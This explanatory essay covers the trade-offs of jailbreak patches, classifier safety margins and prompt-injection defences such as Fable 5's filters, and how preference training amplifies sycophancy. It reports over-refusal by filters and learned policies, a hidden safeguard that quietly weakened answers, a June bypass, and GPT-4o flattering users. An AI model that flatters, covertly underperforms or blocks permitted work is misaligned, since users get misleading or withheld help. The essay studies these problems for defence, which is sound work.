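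For most uses, over-refusal is a side effect rather than a regrettable substitution. The audit shows that a model can refuse under 1% of borderline harmless requests and still resist nearly all toxic ones, so developers can reduce over-refusal without bringing back the old hazard. The fourth question remains open for cybersecurity.

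## Patched jailbreaks, new attack routes and wider filters

When a developer learns of a new jailbreak, it has to decide how much to block. A narrow patch stops the reported prompts and close copies of them but leaves the weakness that made them work, so attackers look for another way in and may harm people if they find one. A broad patch also stops variants that nobody has reported yet, but it blocks more harmless requests from ordinary users.

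### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers, who change their method after seeing how a defence responds. The attackers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although almost no attacks had succeeded against most of the 12 in their original evaluations.

Nobody has a clear way to decide whether two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness, so it is hard to measure how often a patched jailbreak comes back in another form. Ordinary software is easier to study because the flaw is known and an exploit for it either works or doesn't. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI agents on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs. For each vulnerability, one agent wrote an exploit and the other patched the program until the exploit failed. The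 first agent then looked for a different way to exploit the same vulnerability in the patched program.

The attacking agent found a new exploit in 41 of the 101 runs. It found 68 in all, because some patches failed again after being repaired. The patches did not clearly get safer with each repair. The agent succeeded in 41% of first rounds, 37% of second rounds, 53% of third rounds and 50% of fourth rounds, although only 15 runs reached the third round and eight the fourth. In four runs, the agent was still succeeding when the run reached its four-round limit. Iranmanesh and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit on truly distinct exploits, since some may have been the old attack in a new encoding. A re-encoded attack still gets past the patch, so the distinction matters little to anyone relying on it.

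People write patches like this too. In 2016 the maintainers of plexus-utils, a library that unpacks archive files, added a check to keep unpacked files inside the chosen folder. The check compared folder names character by character, so it also accepted a neighbouring folder whose name began the same way. The maintainers had understood the flaw, but their check was slightly too permissive, and they took more than nine years to correct it.

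Making the patching agent respond to each new exploit improved its patches. Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote a separate set of exploits that neither agent saw and that the programs' official fixes block. Patches made in a single attempt, without an exploit to work from, blocked 78.1% of these on average, and patches from the full contest blocked 84.7%. On a second set, which gets past the official fixes, the figures were 42.1% and 62.5%. The contest cost $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for the single attempt.

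The parallel with language models is weaker on side effects. Iranmanesh and colleagues could reject any patch that broke the program's existing tests, and a test for a file unpacker is fairly easy to write. No comparable test suite covers everything people legitimately ask a chatbot, so a developer who widens a filter can't be nearly as sure what else it has blocked.

Attackers can also switch to an open-weight model, as Bianco pointed out, but how much this helps them varies widely by model. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested two automated attackers against three open-weight models protected only by their built-in training. The more successful attacker got harmful answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash on 98% of its targets, but the best result was 30% against GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face's defenders used, and 28% against Kimi K3. These rates don't account for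 attackers retraining a model to stop refusing.

Attackers who switch to a model running on their own machines may also be harder to catch. Anthropic requires traffic on its most capable models to be retained for 30 days, partly so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests. Nobody keeps such a record for a model an attacker runs privately. But an attacker who gives up the strongest model for a weaker one may lose important abilities, in which case the safeguard has done some good even if the attacks continue.

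### Defences that learn from each attack

One response to narrow patches is to keep adding new ones automatically. Le and colleagues built a defence that changes the model's instructions but not its parameters. After each task, a judge (another call to the same model) reviews the full record. If the outcome was harmful, the system writes a short policy that describes the failure, when the policy applies, what to check for and how to respond. It groups related policies under more general ones, which may catch variants that nobody has tried yet. For each new request, the system adds up to three relevant policies, along with the general ones above them, to the model's instructions.

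Both automated attackers could revise their prompts after each failure. The table shows the share of harmful goals they achieved, along with the best result among four existing defences that don't learn.

| Model | Attacker | No added defence | Best fixed defence | Learning defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | A | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | B | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
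| GLM-5.2 | A | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | B | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | A | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | B | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The gains were very large on DeepSeek, which was easy to attack. On the other two models, the learning defence came first every time, but twice it beat the best fixed defence by less than two percentage points.

To see whether continued learning mattered, Le and colleagues froze the policies after the first 100 harmful goals in one long test on GLM-5.2 and let attacker B continue. Over the whole test, the attacker succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen policies and 9.4% when the system kept learning. Most of the benefit therefore came from policies learned during the first 100 goals. Le and colleagues warn that the defence may work less well against attacks unlike those it has learned from.

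The policies also caused some over-refusal. Le and colleagues took 14 policies that the system had written after 11 harmful episodes and applied them to a separate set of harmless tasks. Refusals rose from none to 5.1%, and the model's score on the tasks fell from 66.9% to 64.7%. The score fell further, to 63.1%, when the system kept learning during the harmless tasks. Some of those tasks involved steps that look harmful on their own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked them as harmful, and the system then wrote policies that blocked similar legitimate tasks. Refusal training teaches models to react to innocent cues in a similar way, but here it happens while the model is in use. On a second set of harmless prompts the effect was smaller, with the share the model agreed to answer falling from 97.6% to 96.0%.

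*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit that problem by testing each new rule before using it. The system protects AI agents from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. It starts with 24 detection rules. When an attack gets past them, a language model drafts a new rule, and a verifier tests it on known attacks and harmless material. A draft that misses too many attacks or blocks too much harmless material goes back for revision.

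On one benchmark, attacks succeeded between 20.0% and 33.3% of the time against five undefended agents, and between 2.1% and 5.8% with CAITLYN. That benchmark has no harmless tasks, so it can't show how often CAITLYN wrongly blocks them. On another, CAITLYN held attacks to 2.2% or less but wrongly blocked between 12.9% and 19.4% of harmless requests, while none of the other defences blocked more than 9.7%. The percentages imply only about 31 harmless requests, so the difference is a few cases. They also describe the whole system, not just the rules it wrote for itself. Liang and colleagues attribute the errors to harmless conversations that were built much like the attacks, and a verifier can protect only the kinds of harmless request that someone has thought to give it.

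### Fable 5's wide safety margin

Anthropic used broad filters from the start on Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. It released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted organisations. Anthropic considered the model good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper.

Fable 5's main protection was a set of safety classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier flags a request, the request goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and the user sees a notice. At launch Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate for individual users can differ widely from that average, since a security engineer would trigger the cybersecurity classifier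 far more often than someone planning a holiday.

In July Anthropic published the categories it wanted the cybersecurity classifier to recognise:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
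| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, installing patches | Allow, though some blocks will occur by mistake |

The blocked requests in the last two rows make up the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a developer deliberately blocks. Because a classifier can't separate the categories perfectly, a boundary placed exactly where danger begins would let some dangerous requests through. Moving the boundary further out blocks more of them, and a jailbreak that fools the classifier slightly may then unlock only requests within the margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

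Because most requests are harmless, widening a filter even slightly can affect many people. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 of a million requests are part of an attack. If a wider filter cuts the share of attacks that get through from 2% to 1% but raises the share of harmless requests blocked from 1% to 2%, it stops 10 more harmful requests and blocks 9,990 more harmless ones. That could still be justified if one of the 10 would have shut down a hospital, but might not be if all 10 asked for something any search engine provides.

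The wide margin seems to have worked against attackers. In the launch tests Anthropic reported, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks when nobody tried to evade the safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute did make progress towards one in a short test. But *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes the cybersecurity and biology filters as apparently quite sensitive and frustrating, though consistent with Anthropic's stated views. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

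### From hidden to visible safeguards

Lambert objected much more strongly to a safeguard that users couldn't see. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 might speed up AI development, so it made the model give weaker answers to requests about building frontier language models, without telling the user. The company disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, the document that reports its safety tests, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the backlash, which began within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible and send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it did for cybersecurity requests.

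*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. This explanation fits what Nasr and colleagues found about adaptive attackers. A notice on every blocked request helps honest users, but it also helps attackers work out what the filter blocks, and the developer may respond by widening the filter. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

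However, the hidden safeguard's low error rate may be understated. Someone who receives a weakened answer by mistake has no reason to report it, and may base an experiment on it. A visible fallback notice lets users complain, rephrase the request or use another model, so even if making the safeguard visible caused more mistakes, each one probably did less damage.

### The June bypass and its patch

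Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon reported a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government responded with an export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone.

Anthropic then checked what the researchers had gained from the bypass. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic judged that the bypass had not gone beyond the safety margin.

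Anthropic patched it anyway, training a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company admitted that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase.

Anthropic had an interest in describing the bypass as minor. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a more worrying account. Researchers at Amazon and several other companies apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks, and Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem. Both accounts can be true, because information can be useful for an attack and also be available from eight other models.

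Even a minor bypass can be worth patching, because a technique that reaches the safety margin today may reach something dangerous with more work, and once people know about it they are likely to try. But Anthropic soon relaxed the rule that the bypass had broken. The model's successor, announced in September in *Made with Fable 5.1*, lets ordinary users search for software vulnerabilities, which was most of what the Amazon researchers had done, but still blocks them from writing exploits.

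Anthropic expected the September changes to cut cybersecurity interventions in its coding tool by about 60% per session. Part of that drop came from the rule change, so it doesn't mean that the classifier had become 60% better at telling attackers from defenders. Anthropic reported that an August update had already cut fallbacks in biology by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also suggests a commercial motive, reporting that the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

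### Rating a jailbreak before patching it

The June episode showed how little agreement there was on what counts as a serious jailbreak. In July Anthropic published a draft severity scale, which it was developing with partners that included Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
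- breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn of the technique

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain scores zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it may be.

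Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it before anyone else could would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

By the same reasoning, the June bypass should probably also have scored zero or close to it, since every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration. With an agreed scale, Anthropic could have recorded the technique, watched for more dangerous versions, and left the filter unchanged. Officials would also have had a score to consider, rather than only the news that someone had jailbroken a powerful model.

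One weakness of the draft is that Anthropic can raise a jailbreak's final level above the calculated score but can't lower it, so any error of judgement will be towards overreaction. Another is that the capability score depends on which other models the assessor tests, and a developer that assesses its own product has a reason to find that rival models can do what its own can. If every developer reasoned that way, each could leave a hole open because the others had. The argument for leaving it open is more persuasive when one of the other models is open-weight, since no one can recall it.

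More important for regrettable substitution, the scale rates only the jailbreak, not the patch. A team could correctly rate a jailbreak CJS-2 and still respond with a filter that does more harm than the jailbreak would have, just as regulators could be right about BPA without having looked at BPS. Teams should consider the score alongside an estimate of how many harmless requests each possible patch would block, and for how long.

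### Failed patches and regrettable ones

A narrow patch usually passes the first of the four questions, because it stops a known attack, but it tends to fail the second. Most of the exploits that Iranmanesh and colleagues' agent found in patched programs were further ways through the original flaw, and the open-weight model that an attacker turns to existed before the patch. The patch didn't create those routes, so it is an incomplete repair rather than a regrettable substitution. It could become a regrettable substitution if it pushed attackers towards something worse, for instance from a service that monitors its users to a model that no one monitors. That is plausible, but showing it would take evidence about what real attackers do after a patch, which none of these experiments measured.

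Fable 5's wide margin at launch reduced a serious hazard and caused the extra blocking, which Anthropic foresaw and accepted. It therefore passes the first three questions, but on the fourth it looks more like a harmful side effect than a regrettable substitution. Most sessions never triggered a classifier, blocked users got an answer from a slightly weaker model, and Anthropic later narrowed the margin. People who work entirely in security or biology fared much worse than the average user, and if enough defenders lost help when they needed it, the answer to the fourth question could change.

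The June patch is harder to judge. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier caused more false positives, and a trial on ordinary coding requests would have shown roughly how many. If the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from Haiku 4.5, the patch stopped a technique without reducing the danger much. It then fails on the first question and was simply a poor trade, made under pressure from the government. If CNAS's more worrying account is nearer the truth, the patch did reduce a hazard, and whether it was regrettable depends on how many false positives it added, a figure Anthropic didn't publish.

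## How preference training can increase sycophancy

Preference training shapes every answer a model gives, while refusals and filters affect only the requests they block. Developers adopted it partly to make models safer. A model trained only to predict internet text often makes up facts, produces toxic text or fails to do what the user asked.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI tackled this in GPT-3, an early large language model. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written. It then applied RLHF, using a reward model trained on the contractors' rankings of GPT-3's own answers.

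The resulting model, InstructGPT, did better than GPT-3 on several independent measures. It made things up 21% of the time in tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and it wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages when asked to be respectful.

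If raters tend to choose answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training then makes the language model more likely to agree.

### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provided the first detailed evidence on raters. It analyzed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model predicted the crowdworkers' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer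 more likely to be chosen, and it conflicts with matching the user's beliefs only when those beliefs are wrong.

To study that conflict, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and used them to test the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2. It scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the bare corrections explained nothing and the reward model may have been rewarding detail. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Human crowdworkers also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and the sycophantic answers were the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, so some crowdworkers probably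 chose a sycophantic answer because it convinced them rather than because it flattered them.

A larger study from Meta found a weaker preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

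| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing models | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since a good assistant should agree with a user who is right. The last column matters more for sycophancy, and the datasets differ sharply there. Training on Chatbot Arena votes would reward agreement with bad moral claims, while training on Community Alignment would slightly discourage it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these datasets, so the table doesn't show what a model would learn from them.

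### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a preference among raters makes a model more sycophantic. They treat preference training as a compromise between earning a high reward and staying close to the original model. For a prompt *x*, training looks for the distribution of answers π that maximises

average reward under π − (1/β) × KL(π, π_base)

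Here π_base is the base distribution, the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. β (beta) is the strength of optimisation. A larger β weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model to increase reward.

This problem has an exact solution:

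π_β(*y* | *x*) = π_base(*y* | *x*) × exp(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*)

The left-hand side is the probability of answer *y* after training. It equals the old probability multiplied by a weight, exp(β*r*), and divided by *Z*(*x*). The weight is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power of β times the answer's reward *r*. *Z*(*x*) is the average weight across the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised picture, training makes high-reward answers more common and low-reward answers rarer, but adds no new answers.

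To track sycophancy, let *A* equal 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that

agreement rate after training − agreement rate before = Cov(*A*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*(*x*)

Cov is the covariance between agreement and weight across the base model's answers. It is positive when the agreeing answers tend to have higher weights than the others. *Z* is always positive, so agreement with a false belief rises exactly when the covariance is positive. Over a set of prompts, average agreement rises exactly when the average of the right-hand side is positive.

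Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1.0 and every correction earns 0.6. At β = 2 the weights are e² ≈ 7.39 for agreement and e^1.2 ≈ 3.32 for correction, so the new agreement rate is

(0.3 × 7.39) / (0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 3.32) ≈ 49%

The second column of the table shows how this continues as training gets stronger, and the third shows what happens if the rewards are the other way round:

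| β | Agreement earns 1.0, correction 0.6 | Agreement earns 0.6, correction 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 49% | 16% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |

The same procedure can therefore more than double sycophancy or nearly eliminate it, depending on which answers receive higher rewards. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the first set of rewards would have raised that to about 2% at β = 2 and 7% at β = 5. A model that already gives the correct answer a high probability produces few agreeing answers for training to amplify.

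### The mean-reward condition

When optimisation is weak, exp(β*r*) is close to 1 + β*r*, so agreement rises if agreeing answers earn a higher reward on average than correcting ones.

The average gap comes from the raters' choices. Reward models usually assume that the chance of raters preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between the answers' scores. In the standard version, this difference equals the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the chance that raters choose the first answer divided by the chance that they choose the second. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4, the same as in the example. So a 60:40 preference among raters is enough to produce a model that agrees 76% of the time at β = 5.

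A majority preference for agreement doesn't always have this effect. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of corrections because the few heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins. Weak training would then reduce agreement.

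Average rewards can also mislead under strong optimisation, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while one correction in ten is excellent and earns 2, and the other corrections earn 0. If the model starts at 30% agreement, the rate rises to about 42% at β = 1 but falls to about 17% at β = 3, where excellent corrections make up most of the answers. The reverse can happen if a few agreeing answers earn very high rewards. A developer who measures sycophancy after light training therefore can't assume that more training will move it in the same direction.

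This analysis assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation. Real training has neither, so the formulas are better for explaining the direction of a change than for predicting its size.

### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models: DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), OpenLLaMA-3B and Beaver-7B. They built prompts from questions in TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and similar datasets. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user responded to the model's answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate.

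The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The rate was similar for all three models, regardless of size. They scored corrections higher on most prompts, so optimising against them should often make a model less sycophantic.

They tested that prediction with best-of-*N* selection, in which a model writes *N* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Raising *N* has much the same effect as raising β. They applied it to a version of Llama 3 trained on demonstrations alone. As *N* grew, sycophantic answers became more common where the reward favoured agreement and rarer where it favoured correction. Across all the prompts, the model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

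The 30–40% figure is less reliable than the formulas. The instruction to support the user probably changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, so a reward model that gives higher scores to a confident, encouraging tone would seem to reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this. A few of the questions are also unsuitable. One asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue, but agreeing with that doesn't endorse a false belief.

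### An agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues also propose a repair, which is to subtract a penalty λ (lambda) from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief:

corrected reward = *r* − λ*A*

They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy on a given prompt:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(*m*₁/*m*₀))

where *m*₁ is the average weight exp(β*r*) among agreeing answers and *m*₀ is the average among correcting ones. If corrections already have the higher average weight, the penalty is zero. In the worked example it is 0.4, which brings the reward for agreement down to 0.6 and leaves the model agreeing 30% of the time however strong the training is. Of all the trained models that are no more sycophantic than the original, this one is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it should keep most of the other benefits.

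The penalty keeps sycophancy from rising but doesn't lower it, so a model that began at 30% stays at 30%. The penalty also requires a detector that can recognise agreement, which is often only implied, and someone who knows which beliefs are false. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, the model will learn to exploit them, and if the penalty applies to agreement with true beliefs, it will create a different fault. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N* selection.

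### Is the fault built into preferences?

Some researchers think such repairs can't fully work. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper without experiments, Cheng (2026) argues that the problem is asking people which answer is better. Which answer is better depends on the person, the purpose and many interacting qualities, and a single choice between two answers discards most of that information. Models still learn to agree with the user, because agreement correlates with perceived quality and is easy to learn. Cheng concludes that no amount of preference data can solve the problem and that developers should mainly teach models what is wrong, because errors such as false statements or broken rules are distinct and checkable, and each new prohibition narrows the range of acceptable answers.

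Cheng is right that more data of the same kind won't help. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, the bias remains even with unlimited comparisons. But the same analysis shows that preference data can either increase or reduce sycophancy, and experimental evidence now supports this.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3 7B, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. Its developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Blank and colleagues asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study could answer correctly, then pushed back in 11 different ways, such as telling the model to acknowledge its mistake. The model abandoned its correct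 answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

Human raters did not cause this. For about half of the pairs, the developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write every preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, write every rejected answer. The large model is generally better, but it was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Blank and colleagues also trained on versions of the data written by other pairs of models. The more sycophantic the writer of the preferred answers was relative to the writer of the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the trained model tended to be (R² = 0.76 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Training only on the original Qwen pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the labels were swapped, so that the tiny model's answers counted as preferred, the rate was 0.6%.

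This is strong evidence that sycophancy isn't inherent in learning from preferences, because only the direction of the preference changed, while the prompts, answers and method stayed the same. Swapping the labels isn't a practical remedy, since it trains a model to imitate a much weaker one. But sycophancy can also fall during ordinary preference training. It fell slightly during DPO in Tülu 3, another open model, for which an AI judge chose the preferred answers from a varied pool.

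The experiment also shows that a developer could read through preference data that increases sycophancy and find nothing alarming. The OLMo data contained no open examples of a model giving in to a user who was wrong. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs had little effect. Testing the trained model, however, would have revealed the increase immediately.

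Cheng's own examples don't fit the argument very well either. One is KTO, a method that trains a model on single answers labeled desirable or undesirable and gives extra weight to the undesirable ones. When Blank and colleagues used KTO on the OLMo data, it made the model at least as sycophantic as DPO did, though KTO also uses positive labels and so isn't a pure test of learning from prohibitions. Another example is Anthropic's Claude, which Cheng describes as less sycophantic because Anthropic trained it with a written list of principles. Cheng's source for this is Sharma and colleagues, but they found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when challenged. Recent Claude models did very well in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, but these models differ from their competitors in many ways, and nobody has shown that the principles are the reason.

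Training on written principles can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that followed such instructions. They first tested 20 values selected because they seemed likely to cause trouble. For all 20, the model showed more inappropriate agreement when the judge favoured the value than when it favoured the opposite, but the difference was small, with averages of 39.9% and 36.9%. With 20 randomly chosen values, inappropriate agreement rose for some and fell for others. Still, an AI judge used as a drop-in replacement for human raters can carry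 the same hazard.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed almost anything they wrote. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. The company's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), added that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

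The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Under the mean-reward condition, a thumbs signal with a minority of the weight can make training favour agreement over correction. Suppose the primary signal scores correction 0.2 higher than agreement, while the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.6 higher than correction. If the thumbs signal makes up 10% of the total reward, correction still earns 0.12 more on average. At 30%, agreement earns 0.04 more, and training starts to push the model towards agreement. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

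Thumbs ratings may be an especially risky kind of feedback because ChatGPT users rate replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. The high figure for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena, where people also vote on answers to their own prompts, fits the conjecture, though that dataset differs from the others in several respects.

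OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers noted that its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured it. The company chose to rely on the positive evaluation and trial results over the testers' impressions.

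A user trial was a poor check on sycophancy. If people give higher ratings to a model that agrees with them, a more sycophantic model will do better in the trial, as it does in training. The testers' impressions were weaker evidence in most respects, but they didn't have this bias toward agreement.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old model back first and paying users got it later on 29 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

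OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison of the model with and without each change, so the role of the thumbs signal is likely but unproven. Fortune (2025) reported a rival theory from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have obtained the system prompt from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on the Sunday as an emergency measure, so differences are to be expected whatever the original cause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the behaviour contradicted the company's published specification, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy.

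### Preference training and the four questions

Preference training clearly does well on the first question, because InstructGPT made up fewer facts and produced less toxic text than GPT-3. The answer to the second varies by model. Blank and colleagues compared each model before and after DPO and found that sycophancy increased greatly in OLMo 3 and decreased slightly in Tülu 3. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so pretraining and training on demonstrations must also have contributed.

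Developers could have found the harm beforehand by asking a model a factual question and then disputing its answer, which takes a few minutes. Sharma and colleagues trace the worry about sycophancy to an essay by Ajeya Cotra, published in 2021, the year before InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues also reported that InstructGPT sometimes responded as if false premises in its instructions were true.

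Whether the result is worse overall depends on the alternative. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 given worked examples in its prompt, with a model trained only on demonstrations, and with models trained on public collections of language tasks. Raters preferred InstructGPT to all of them, including in 71% of comparisons with the prompted GPT-3. That evidence is partly circular, because the training aimed for raters' approval, and a model that flattered them would also have won. The gains in truthfulness don't depend on raters' approval in the same way, but most were measured against plain GPT-3, not the demonstration-only model.

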